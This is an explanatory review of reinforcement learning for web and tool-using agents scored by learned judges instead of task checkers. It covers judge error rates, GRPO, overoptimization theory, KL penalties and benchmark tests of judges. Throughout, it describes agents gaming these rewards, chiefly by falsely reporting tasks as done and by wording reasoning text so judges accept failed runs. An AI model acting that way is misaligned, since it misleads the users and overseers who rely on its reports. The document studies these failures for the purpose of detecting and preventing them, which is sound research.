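# How web and tool-using agents exploit learned success rewards when no task checker exists

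## How agents are trained on a learned judgment of success

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a browser for a person by searching, clicking, filling in forms and reporting back. Many web agents use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text and so can work from screenshots. Web agents are one kind of tool-using agent. Others operate a desktop computer, a phone or a set of software functions. Developers commonly start with a general-purpose model, train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that received a high reward.

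In mathematics or programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with the known one or by running tests. Many web tasks have no such program, so developers use a second model to judge whether the agent's attempt succeeded, and they train the agent on that judgment. When the judgment is wrong, the agent can receive reward without doing the task.

### One episode

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained visual agents on live websites. Each episode begins with a web address and an instruction in ordinary language. At each step the agent receives a screenshot and text giving the current address, the open tabs, and a short note on what its last action did (for example, that a click opened a page or a scroll moved nothing). The agent writes out its reasoning and then calls one or more of thirteen tools for clicking, typing, scrolling, managing tabs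 and so on. The browser carries out the calls and returns a new screenshot. An episode can finish successfully only when the agent calls one of these tools, "done", which ends the episode and delivers the agent's final answer to the user. Otherwise the episode stops when the agent runs out of steps (15 in the first stage of training, 30 in the second) or when the browser or the site fails.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction through the observations, actions and written reasoning to the final answer. In one trajectory that Yang and colleagues print, the agent was asked to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. It typed "dentist" into the search box of a health directory, applied the five-star filter, and called "done" with a name, a street address and a distance of 0.2 miles. But the agent had never changed the directory's location, so the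 directory searched around Quincy, Washington, and the distance was measured from the wrong place. Someone who read only the answer would have little reason to doubt it, because it is specific and sounds complete.

### What a task checker does, and where it is missing

A task checker is a program that decides success by inspecting the result or the state of the environment. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), for example, agents train on replicas of websites. The checker reads the replica's database and a log of events, never the transcript of the agent's work, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, also trained a web agent on yes-or-no rewards for task success, using self-hosted sites and rule-based checks.

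On a live website, the trainer cannot check the database, because it belongs to the shop or the airline, and the pages may change between attempts. Tasks that need an account are even harder to check, since the result (an order, a sent message, a changed setting) is visible only after logging in, which agents in training often cannot do. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on live sites in *OpAgent*. They gave a score of −1 to any run that hit a login wall or a network failure, and then discarded those runs. This keeps bad luck from distorting the training signal, but it also means the agent learns little from tasks that need an account.

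Open-ended requests are also difficult because there may be no single right result to compare against. *Weblica* (2026), a system for training visual web agents, uses a model to judge success because many navigation tasks are hard to check with a program or by matching text strings. Even where a checker is possible, somebody has to write it. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe programmatic evaluators as precise but laborious to design and hard to scale to open-ended tasks.

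Of the thirteen training pipelines in Yang and colleagues' overview, the three that trained on the open web all took their reward from a judge, meaning a language or vision-language model that decides whether a trajectory succeeded or failed. The four with rule-based rewards used simulated sites, self-hosted sites, or no interactive environment.

Without a checker, it is also harder to find out whether the training worked. "True success" here means that the agent actually did the task, according to the best independent evidence a study has, and the quality of that evidence varies a good deal. The cleanest designs use tasks that do have a checker and hide its results from the judge. *VeriCUA* (2026), for instance, trains the same agent several times, changing only the source of the reward, and uses an executable evaluator as the ground truth. To test judges directly, it uses only trajectories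 whose outcome stayed the same across six re-executions. Studies on live sites often rely on another model to measure success. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4o or o4-mini, both OpenAI models, to judge success on their three benchmarks. Success rates measured this way cannot reveal mistakes that the training judge and the test judge share.

### Three sources of a learned reward

A learned trajectory reward is a score that a model, rather than a task checker, gives to a trajectory. The model can get its standard of success from three different sources.

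A reward model can learn from demonstrations alone. Developers train a model, called a discriminator, to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's, and reward the agent for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes training that alternates between improving the agent against a fixed discriminator and retraining the discriminator on the agent's new behavior. The training labels record only who produced the behavior, not whether it succeeded, so an unorthodox attempt that works can score poorly, and a failed one that resembles the demonstrations can score well. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) applies this principle to a language-model agent, scoring single steps instead of whole trajectories, and tests it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. *Escaping the Verifier*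 (2025) applies a related method to number puzzles, mathematics and poetry, which involve no browser or environment that the agent can change.

A second kind of model learns from attempts already labeled as successes or failures. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with a modest set of web tasks that had working checkers. They rewrote the tasks, swapped in new place and product names, adjusted the checkers to match, and ran agents on the result. They then used the checkers' verdicts on those runs to train a classifier that could judge tasks without a checker. The classifier answers YES or NO, and the reward is 1 if it gives YES the higher probability. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned a judge, for desktop software, which takes in the whole sequence of screens and marks individual steps as right or wrong.

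The third option requires no training. Developers give a strong general-purpose model the trajectory and ask whether the agent completed the task. This is quick to set up, but Yang and colleagues count 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 in a typical training run, costing about $545. To avoid the expense, they trained a smaller judge on 12,500 trajectories labeled with GPT-4.1's verdicts. This judge is technically a classifier trained on labeled successes and failures, but its labels come from a prompted judge, not from a checker, so it can learn GPT-4.1's mistakes.

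A judge's input matters as much as how the judge was built, because its verdict cannot reflect facts missing from that input.

| Source | Judge | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Trained on checker labels | Instruction, past actions, code of the final page | YES or NO |
| Yang and colleagues | Prompted GPT-4.1, or a smaller model trained on its verdicts | Instruction, final answer, three recent screenshots, action history with the browser's notes | SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS |
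| *Weblica* | Prompted GPT-4o | Task description, actions, screenshots | Success or failure |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompted model | Screenshots from the whole trajectory | Scores for completion, accuracy of actions and efficiency |

Most of the evidence on web and tool-using agents concerns trained classifiers and prompted judges. None of the thirteen pipelines in the overview by Yang and colleagues takes its reward from a discriminator trained on demonstrations. Findings about judges shouldn't be assumed to apply to discriminators, because a judge is meant to estimate success, even if it does so badly, while a discriminator measures how closely the agent's behavior resembles the demonstrations. Developers also usually freeze a judge during a training run, so its blind spots persist and the agent has time to find them. A discriminator keeps retraining on the agent's latest behavior, but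 whether that makes it safer or only creates different problems would have to be tested separately.

### The group-relative update

Several of these systems turn verdicts into learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, say *G* times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. The method then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

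$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above its group's average (a positive advantage) and less likely if it scored below (a negative advantage). A cap limits how much a single update can change the likelihood of any one word or action. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, every turn of a trajectory receives the same advantage, so a misleading final sentence gets as much credit as a shrewd search.

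Their groups contain five attempts. If the judge accepts two and rejects three, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, which gives each accepted attempt an advantage of roughly +1.22 and each rejected one about −0.82. The formula uses only the judge's decisions, so a false success, meaning a failed attempt that the judge accepts, earns the same +1.22 as a real one.

The judge's errors have the largest effect on hard tasks. Suppose all five attempts fail. With an accurate judge, the rewards are all zero, no attempt scores above the average, and Yang and colleagues discard the group. If the judge wrongly accepts one attempt, that attempt gets an advantage of +2, the largest possible in a group of five with yes-or-no rewards. A large advantage is useful when a rare success is real, because the agent should learn from it, but the formula gives a wrongly accepted failure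 the same advantage.

Some of a judge's mistakes are more harmful than others. Mistakes that fall randomly across attempts mostly add noise and favor no particular behavior. The agent can learn to exploit a mistake that tends to occur when it does something it can repeat, such as using a certain phrase in its final answer or stopping on a certain type of page. Repeated updates can then lead to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true success stalls or falls.

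Other training rules depend on the judge in the same way. *WebGym* (2026) keeps only the trajectories that count as successful and makes them more likely. Sun and colleagues apply GRPO to single steps, rewarding actions that match those their judge marked correct. Judges can also shape an agent before reinforcement learning starts. *Weblica* used its judge to select 51,700 trajectories for the agent to imitate, so a false success that passed the filter would have served as a demonstration.

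### Four ways to fail at buying notebooks

An invented task helps define the failures. A user with an account at an online stationer tells an agent to "order two notebooks for delivery by Friday". True success means the shop has accepted an order for two notebooks and promises to deliver them by Friday. On a replica of the shop, a checker could read the quantity, date and status from the orders table. On the real site, a judge has to work from something like the last few screenshots, the list of actions and the agent's closing message.

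Suppose the payment page rejects the card, but the agent calls "done" and reports that two notebooks will arrive on Thursday. This is a false claim of completion, in which the final answer asserts a result that does not exist in the environment. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer and falsely reported that it had. The screenshots did not show whether the setting was on, so a second agent, assigned to verify the first, had to operate the computer itself and run several commands to establish the failure.

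Early stopping is different because the closing message may be honest. The agent puts two notebooks in the basket, calls "done", and reports that the basket is ready for checkout. The report is true, but the agent has not placed the order. The definition covers only cases in which the agent could have continued. Many web episodes end at an obstacle that persistence would not remove. When Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed trajectories, they attributed 51 to access and environment problems, such as pages that would not load and tests meant to keep out bots. An agent that gives up at such an obstacle and says so has failed the task but has not stopped early in this sense.

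In another attempt, the agent completes checkout and reaches a confirmation page for two notebooks, but it has left delivery on standard, so the parcel will come on Monday. This is a plausible trajectory without the goal. The record looks like a successful purchase, and a cursory reading would miss the one unmet condition. The dentist search is another example, as is a case from Xiong and colleagues in which an agent had to set a line length in the code editor VS Code and entered the right value, 50, in a related but wrong setting. The judging methods they compared with their own checked only that the value was there.

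These real cases only show what the failures look like. An agent can make any of these mistakes through incompetence, and in the dentist case the judge rejected the run because the town was wrong, so training would have discouraged that mistake. To show that the reward caused a failure, we need evidence that the failure became more common during training while the judge kept accepting it.

The remaining failure, drift toward demonstration style, is most likely with rewards learned from demonstrations. Suppose the expert shoppers in the recordings compare a few products, open the reviews, and restate the user's conditions before they pay. An agent can copy these habits, down to the wording, and get higher and higher scores from the discriminator while its orders go through no more often than before. Part of the difficulty is that the habits are not bad ones. They always accompany a completed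 purchase in the demonstrations, so a model that has only learned to recognize the experts may reward the habits whether or not the purchase goes through.

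## What theory says about optimizing an imperfect success reward

A judge that returns yes or no can err in two ways. The share of failed attempts that it accepts is its false-positive rate (FPR), and the share of successful attempts that it rejects is its false-negative rate (FNR). Failure recall is therefore 1 − FPR, and success recall is 1 − FNR. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into a single number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

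$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and a judge that accepts attempts at random has a *J* of 0, whatever its acceptance rate. A judge with a negative *J* accepts a larger share of failures than of successes. Much of what follows uses a hypothetical judge that accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, which gives it a *J* of 0.75.

### Random errors slow learning down

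Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded. Let *s* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let *r* be the judge's reward. A success earns 1 − FNR on average and a failure earns FPR, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \mathrm{FPR} + J s$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, use this equation to explain why random errors do limited harm. Every attempt receives the constant FPR on average, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If the agent truly succeeds with probability *p*, what remains is

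$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(s - p)$$

The imperfect judge multiplies the signal a perfect judge would give, *s* − *p*, by *J*. As long as *J* is positive, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign. In a group of five, changing one verdict from "reject" to "accept" raises that attempt's advantage by 1.63 to 2, depending on how many of the other four the judge accepted. The expected gap in advantage between a success and a failure is therefore *J* times a number in that range.

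Rad and colleagues extend the argument to a whole training run. They treat each attempt as a choice among a few recurring ways of responding, some right and some wrong. The total probability of the wrong ones shrinks toward zero if *J* is positive, stays constant if *J* is zero, and grows toward one if *J* is negative. Noise that leaves *J* positive therefore slows training without changing where it ends. They estimate that with a *J* of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. When they trained on Python problems and flipped verdicts at random, the results moved in the predicted directions.

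This result depends on several conditions besides a positive *J*:

- The errors have to be random among attempts at the same task. Error rates can differ between tasks, because GRPO compares attempts only within a task. A judge that is lenient about flights and strict about shopping causes no trouble of this kind if its *J* is positive on both.
- The agent must sometimes succeed. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training cannot reinforce a way of responding that the agent never tries.
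- The errors must average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts random flips, which experimenters draw afresh on each pass through the data, with the errors of real checkers, which persist on particular tasks. A frozen judge that misreads a certain confirmation page will probably misread it every time.
- Training must run long enough, with nothing pulling the agent back toward its starting point. Gupta and Joshi conclude that under a fixed training budget, or with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random errors lower final accuracy as well.

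### Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds

*J* describes the judge alone. Precision, the share of accepted trajectories that truly succeeded, also depends on the agent. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, derive it from Bayes' rule in an appendix to their work on a judging system for agents that operate graphical interfaces:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{success recall}}{p \times \text{success recall} + (1-p) \times \mathrm{FPR}}$$

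Take an agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts. Out of 100 attempts, the invented judge accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures. It accepts 35 in all, and 19 of those are real, so precision is about 54%. The same judge looks much better or much worse with other agents:

| True success | Average reward | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 83% |
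| 80% | 0.80 | 95% |

This matters when developers choose a judge by its benchmark score. Li and colleagues' benchmark contains 700 successes and 709 failures. That balance is sensible for comparing judges, but precision measured on it will overstate a judge's precision for an agent that mostly fails.

Li and colleagues use the formula to argue for stricter judges. Suppose a change to the judge lowers success recall by δ and the false-positive rate by Δ. Precision rises if

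$$\text{success recall} \times \Delta > \mathrm{FPR} \times \delta$$

with both rates taken before the change. For the invented judge the condition is easy to meet, because its success recall is almost five times its false-positive rate. Lowering success recall from 95% to 90% while halving the false-positive rate to 10% raises precision from 54% to 69%. *J*, which Li and colleagues call the preference margin, rises too, from 0.75 to 0.80.

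The two measures can also disagree, since *J* rises only if Δ is larger than δ. If success recall had dropped to 80% for the same halving of false positives, precision would still have risen to 67%, but *J* would have fallen to 0.70. The better measure depends on the training rule. When developers keep only the accepted trajectories and train the agent to imitate them, precision is the share of those trajectories that actually succeeded. Under GRPO with random errors, *J* is the better guide, but it weighs the two error rates equally. In the Python runs by Rad and colleagues, false positives did more harm at the same *J*. With a *J* of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

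Li and colleagues limit their argument to judges that already have high recall, and the reason is clearest when successes are rare. Suppose the agent succeeds on 2% of attempts at a hard task and trains in groups of five attempts. With the invented judge, about 9% of groups contain a real success that the judge accepts. A much stricter judge might accept half of all successes and 5% of failures. Precision would nearly double, from 9% to 17%, but the share of groups with an accepted real success would fall to about 5%, and *J* would drop from 0.75 to 0.45. The agent would have fewer real successes to learn from, and five out of six accepted attempts would still be failures. On such tasks, a stricter judge alone can't produce a clean signal. The agent needs easier tasks or a better starting policy, or the judge needs better evidence.

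### When the agent can choose the error

So far, the judge has been equally likely to accept any failure. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a systematic error as one that depends on the task and on what the model wrote. For example, the judge might accept wrong answers that contain a particular word. The judge's error rates can then change during training, because the model can learn to trigger the error or avoid it.

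Return to the order for two notebooks. An honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and earns 0.35 on average. Suppose the agent can also skip the checkout and report that the order is confirmed for Thursday, and that the judge accepts this report 90% of the time. The false claim earns 0.9, so GRPO favors it. If the agent makes false claims in 1% of attempts at the start and its skill at honest attempts doesn't change, training moves down this table:

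| Share of false claims | Average reward | True success | FPR | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | 19.8% | 21% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 10% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 2% | 84% | 0.11 |

The average reward more than doubles while true success falls almost to zero. The judge is unchanged, but its false-positive rate rises because the agent produces more of the failures that the judge often misses.

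*J* stays positive throughout, which is consistent with the earlier result because *J* compares successes with failures, whereas training compares actions the agent can repeat. The agent can claim success whenever it chooses, but an honest attempt may fail, and would earn more than the false claim only if it succeeded more than 93% of the time.

The assumption about skill matters because training also reinforces the honest attempts that worked, and those earn 0.95, slightly more than the false claim. If the agent got better at checkout as quickly as it learned to make the false claim, training would slightly favor real successes. But the claim will often be easier to learn, because it takes one sentence, while a purchase takes a series of correct actions on a site that may behave differently each time.

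Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for this kind of decline. They assume that the judge never rejects a success, and they model training as smooth, noise-free improvement of the reward. Let *A* be the judge's acceptance rate and *h* the share of accepted attempts that are false successes, so that *h* is 1 minus precision. True success falls while the reward rises whenever

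$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dA}{dt}$$

The left side is the true success lost as false successes make up a larger share of the accepted pool, and the right side is the true success gained because the judge accepts more attempts overall.

They also derive when *h* grows. Let $g_S$, $g_F$ and $g_N$ be the directions of change in the model's parameters that make real successes, false successes and rejected attempts more likely. Then *h* grows exactly when

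$$(g_F - g_S)\cdot(g_S - g_N) + h\,\lVert g_F - g_S\rVert^2 > 0$$

The term with *h* is never negative. It reflects that false successes contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so their influence grows as they become more common. The other term is positive when the changes that distinguish real successes from rejected attempts also favor false successes over real ones. Confident, specific closing reports could make this term positive because successful agents write them, unsuccessful but honest agents mostly don't, and agents making false claims always do.

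In simulations by Moya and colleagues, reward and true success both improved when *h* started at 10%. When *h* started at 30%, true success improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. The invented judge, with its precision of 54%, would start at an *h* of 46%, but thresholds from a simulation can't be carried over to a web agent.

Not every systematic error is dangerous. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the agent can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues add that the outcome depends on how common the trigger is at the start and on whether the behavior around it tends to accompany right or wrong answers. In their experiments, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. These errors are usually milder because they mainly withhold reward, and an agent can learn to avoid whatever makes the judge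 reject good work. The greater harm from false positives is a better reason to use strict judges than the precision formula is.

Studying the training data can't show developers which accepted attempts actually failed. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record (every task, response, verdict and update) looks the same whether all the accepted attempts succeeded or some failed, because an attempt's actual success affects the record only through the judge's verdict. So no method that relies on that record alone can guarantee fewer false successes without risking the loss of real ones. Such a guarantee requires independent labels for at least some accepted attempts.

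Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative updates. Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap, but they analyze the plain reward gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Learned reward and gold reward

Researchers measured overoptimization well before anyone trained web agents on a judge's verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models that answer a prompt with a single reply. Human ratings are expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that this model had labeled, and optimized a language model against each one.

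They tracked both rewards against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. This quantity measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability of an output *y* under the optimized model, and π₀(*y*) is its probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

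As the divergence grew, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two curves. One is for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* replies and the reward model picks one. The other is for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

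The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods, but in both, α describes how quickly optimization helps at first and β how quickly the benefit shrinks. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/2β for best-of-*n* and at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

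Their explanation for the fall in gold reward resembles the distinction between random and exploitable errors. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, some of the optimization would select for noise, but the gold reward would keep rising. Since it fell, they attribute most of the decline to the model producing replies unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer tracked quality.

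Gao and colleagues found that more comparison data helped, but they didn't find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons behind the reward model, *K* the KL divergence that training may use, σ the spread of true reward across replies, and *q* the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Then the average gain in true reward satisfies

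$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

The reasoning is that *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* replies, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the budget *K* grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller budget leaves improvement unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. If the attainable gain is simplified to grow in proportion to √log *M*, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%.

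Tests of the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The tests reweighted or selected replies from a fixed model instead of training it, so they don't show how reinforcement learning behaves near the limit.

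### What a KL penalty can do

An obvious response is to penalize the agent for moving away from its starting policy. The training objective becomes the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from that policy, so a larger λ keeps the agent closer to it.

Gao and colleagues found that models trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. It also raised the learned reward at each KL divergence, which widened the gap between the learned and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

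Later evidence on KL penalties is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, while training an 8-billion-parameter model against a trained judge. According to a stronger judge, the model exploited its reward to a similar degree at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty prevented the worst exploitation of a small prompted judge on school mathematics. Without the penalty, the model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A penalty on the size of the gradient gave better final accuracy than the KL penalty. These findings are compatible if a KL penalty works like early stopping, because it would then look useful compared with a run that continued far past its peak.

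Theory gives little reason to expect more from the penalty. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the penalty makes training settle at an intermediate success rate, which is better than the starting model's but short of perfect if *J* is positive, and worse than the starting model's if *J* is negative. The notebook example behaves similarly if the agent chooses only between an honest attempt and a false claim. The penalized optimum then multiplies the starting odds of a false claim by exp(0.55/λ), where 0.55 is the difference in average reward between the two. Starting from 1%, false claims rise to about 3% of attempts when λ is 0.5 and about 71% when λ is 0.1, so the penalty limits the increase but doesn't prevent it.

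*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as "a last-resort hedge" that limits the harm from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs dropped the KL penalty, partly because a model may have to move far from its starting point to reason well. Web agents face the same trade-off, since a penalty strong enough to suppress false claims of success may also keep the agent from learning to complete a checkout.

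### Which assumptions fail for web agents

The fitted curves describe scores without a fixed ceiling, but a yes-or-no reward can't exceed 1. Once the judge accepts every attempt at a task, learning on that task stops, so true success may level off at a poor value instead of falling steadily as the curves for single replies suggest. The bound of Aouad and colleagues also assumes that true reward follows a bell curve, with a better reply always possible, but an agent can't do better than completing an order. A prompted judge also has no *M* to put in the formula, because nobody trained it on comparisons of trajectories.

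KL divergence is also a poor measure of harm over a long trajectory. An agent can reword its reasoning at every step and accumulate a large divergence without affecting the outcome, while a false closing sentence changes very little text. In the notebook example, going from false claims in 1% of attempts to false claims in all of them produces a divergence of about 4.6 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for picking the best of 1,000 replies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while keeping KL divergence small.

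They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their laws might not hold for models that could. A web agent has more opportunity to do so than a model that writes one reply, because it influences much of the evidence the judge receives. It writes the final answer and decides which page is on the screen when the episode ends.

The random-error model also has a problem with long trajectories, because a judge often sees only part of what happened. Suppose one order goes through, and another fails after the last screenshot because the bank declines the payment. If the judge receives the same screenshots, actions and closing message in both cases, it can't tell them apart. Its *J* on such attempts is zero, even if its average over all attempts is high, and rerunning the judge on the same record won't help.

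## Tests of judges on finished trajectories

The invented judge in the previous section accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. To measure these rates for a real judge, researchers collect finished trajectories, have people label which ones succeeded, and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. In the broadest test so far, the average rates were close to those of the invented judge, but judges differed widely, and some kinds of failure got past nearly all of them.

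### The design of OSReward

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 judges on new trajectories from live websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks, with some runs lasting 100 steps. An automatic filter then discarded runs spoiled by bot checks, network failures or frozen machines, so that the remaining failures would be the agents' own.

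Three annotators independently labeled each of the 1,128 remaining trajectories after reading every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75%. Senior reviewers settled the rest in discussion and dropped 109 trajectories with quality problems. The final set contains 1,019 trajectories, with 440 successes and 579 failures. True success here means that people who read the whole record judged the task done. An answer that the agent hadn't obtained or confirmed through the environment counted as a failure even if it was correct.

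The judges were general-purpose models not trained to judge. Each received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The prompt contained the same strict rule and a warning that the agent's text might wrongly claim success and that the listed actions might not have worked.

### Accuracy and leniency

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human label most often, on 89.7% of trajectories. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed at 89.5%, and the weakest judge reached 69.4%. Judges with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes, as four of them show. The values in the last two columns are calculated from the measured recalls using the previous section's formulas.

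| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | *J* | Precision for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.80 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 0.65 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 0.66 | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 0.46 | 32% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o have almost the same *J*, so they would be about equally useful for GRPO if their errors were purely random. But if developers used them to select trajectories for imitation from an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, 30% of the trajectories GPT-5.2 selected would be failures, compared with 56% for GPT-4o. *Weblica* used GPT-4o for this purpose, although with its own prompt and inputs.

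Of the 27 judges, 23 erred in the same direction as GPT-4o. They were more likely to accept a failed trajectory than to reject a successful one. On average, all 27 judges accepted 93% of successes and 23% of failures.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues report that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one among the strongest judges. The data contained more failed runs than successful ones, but with equal error rates on both, that would have produced a ratio of only 1.3 to one. A model sorted the mistakes into types, and people checked its work. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a run in which the agent stopped short of the goal, typically while claiming to have finished. In other wrong acceptances, the agent acted on a plausible but wrong target, or something went wrong midway and left no trace in the final screens. Judges also rejected some successful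 runs that had taken an unexpected route.

They also say that every judge's most common mistake is accepting incomplete tasks, which makes up at least 48% of its errors. This can't be true of all 27 judges, because GPT-5.2's recalls imply about 119 wrong rejections and only 45 wrong acceptances of any kind. They probably mean the seven judges whose errors they plot.

Every judge lost at least 20 points of accuracy on a subset of 284 hard cases. Most of these cases came from the trajectories on which the annotators had disagreed, and senior reviewers examined each one again. About 70% are failures, many with records that read like completed tasks. The mean accuracy was 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was again the best judge, at 69.7%. Rejecting every trajectory would have given the same score, but Claude Opus 4.8 still had some ability to tell successes from failures, with a *J* of about 0.40. GPT-4o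 accepted 83% of the hard failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5%.

Longer reasoning improved weak judges' scores by up to 2.8 points and the strongest judge's by 0.4. A majority vote of three strong judges beat the best single judge by about a point. Sun, Cheng and colleagues estimate that a modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 from GPT-5.5. These prices give developers a reason to choose cheaper judges, but most of the cheap judges in this test were lenient.

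### What the verdicts depend on

To find out which inputs matter, Sun, Cheng and colleagues changed one at a time and reran twelve of the judges:

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots, or no marker showing where the agent clicked | Less than half a point | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

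For comparison, rerunning a judge on identical input with some randomness in its output flipped 6–9% of verdicts, so the changes to the screenshots had no more effect than this randomness. Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. All these settings kept at least one screenshot, so the results show that extra screenshots added little, but they don't show that judges ignore what is on the screen.

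Removing all the text caused a much larger drop, especially on websites, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed. Most of the drop seems to come from losing the actions, since removing the reasoning alone caused a drop of only 1.8 points. But that figure may understate the influence of what the agent writes about its own success. On the web, the action that ends an episode also contains the agent's final answer, so a claim of success at the end could remain in the input after the reasoning was removed.

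Sun, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's text, which makes it easy to accept a failed run that ends with a claim of success. This is plausible, but these averages can't establish it. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped the judges overall. To show that it also makes them lenient, one would need to know whether failure recall rises when the text is removed.

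*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Changing only the agent's reasoning text, while keeping the actions and screenshots the same, sharply increased the number of failed trajectories that judges marked as successful.

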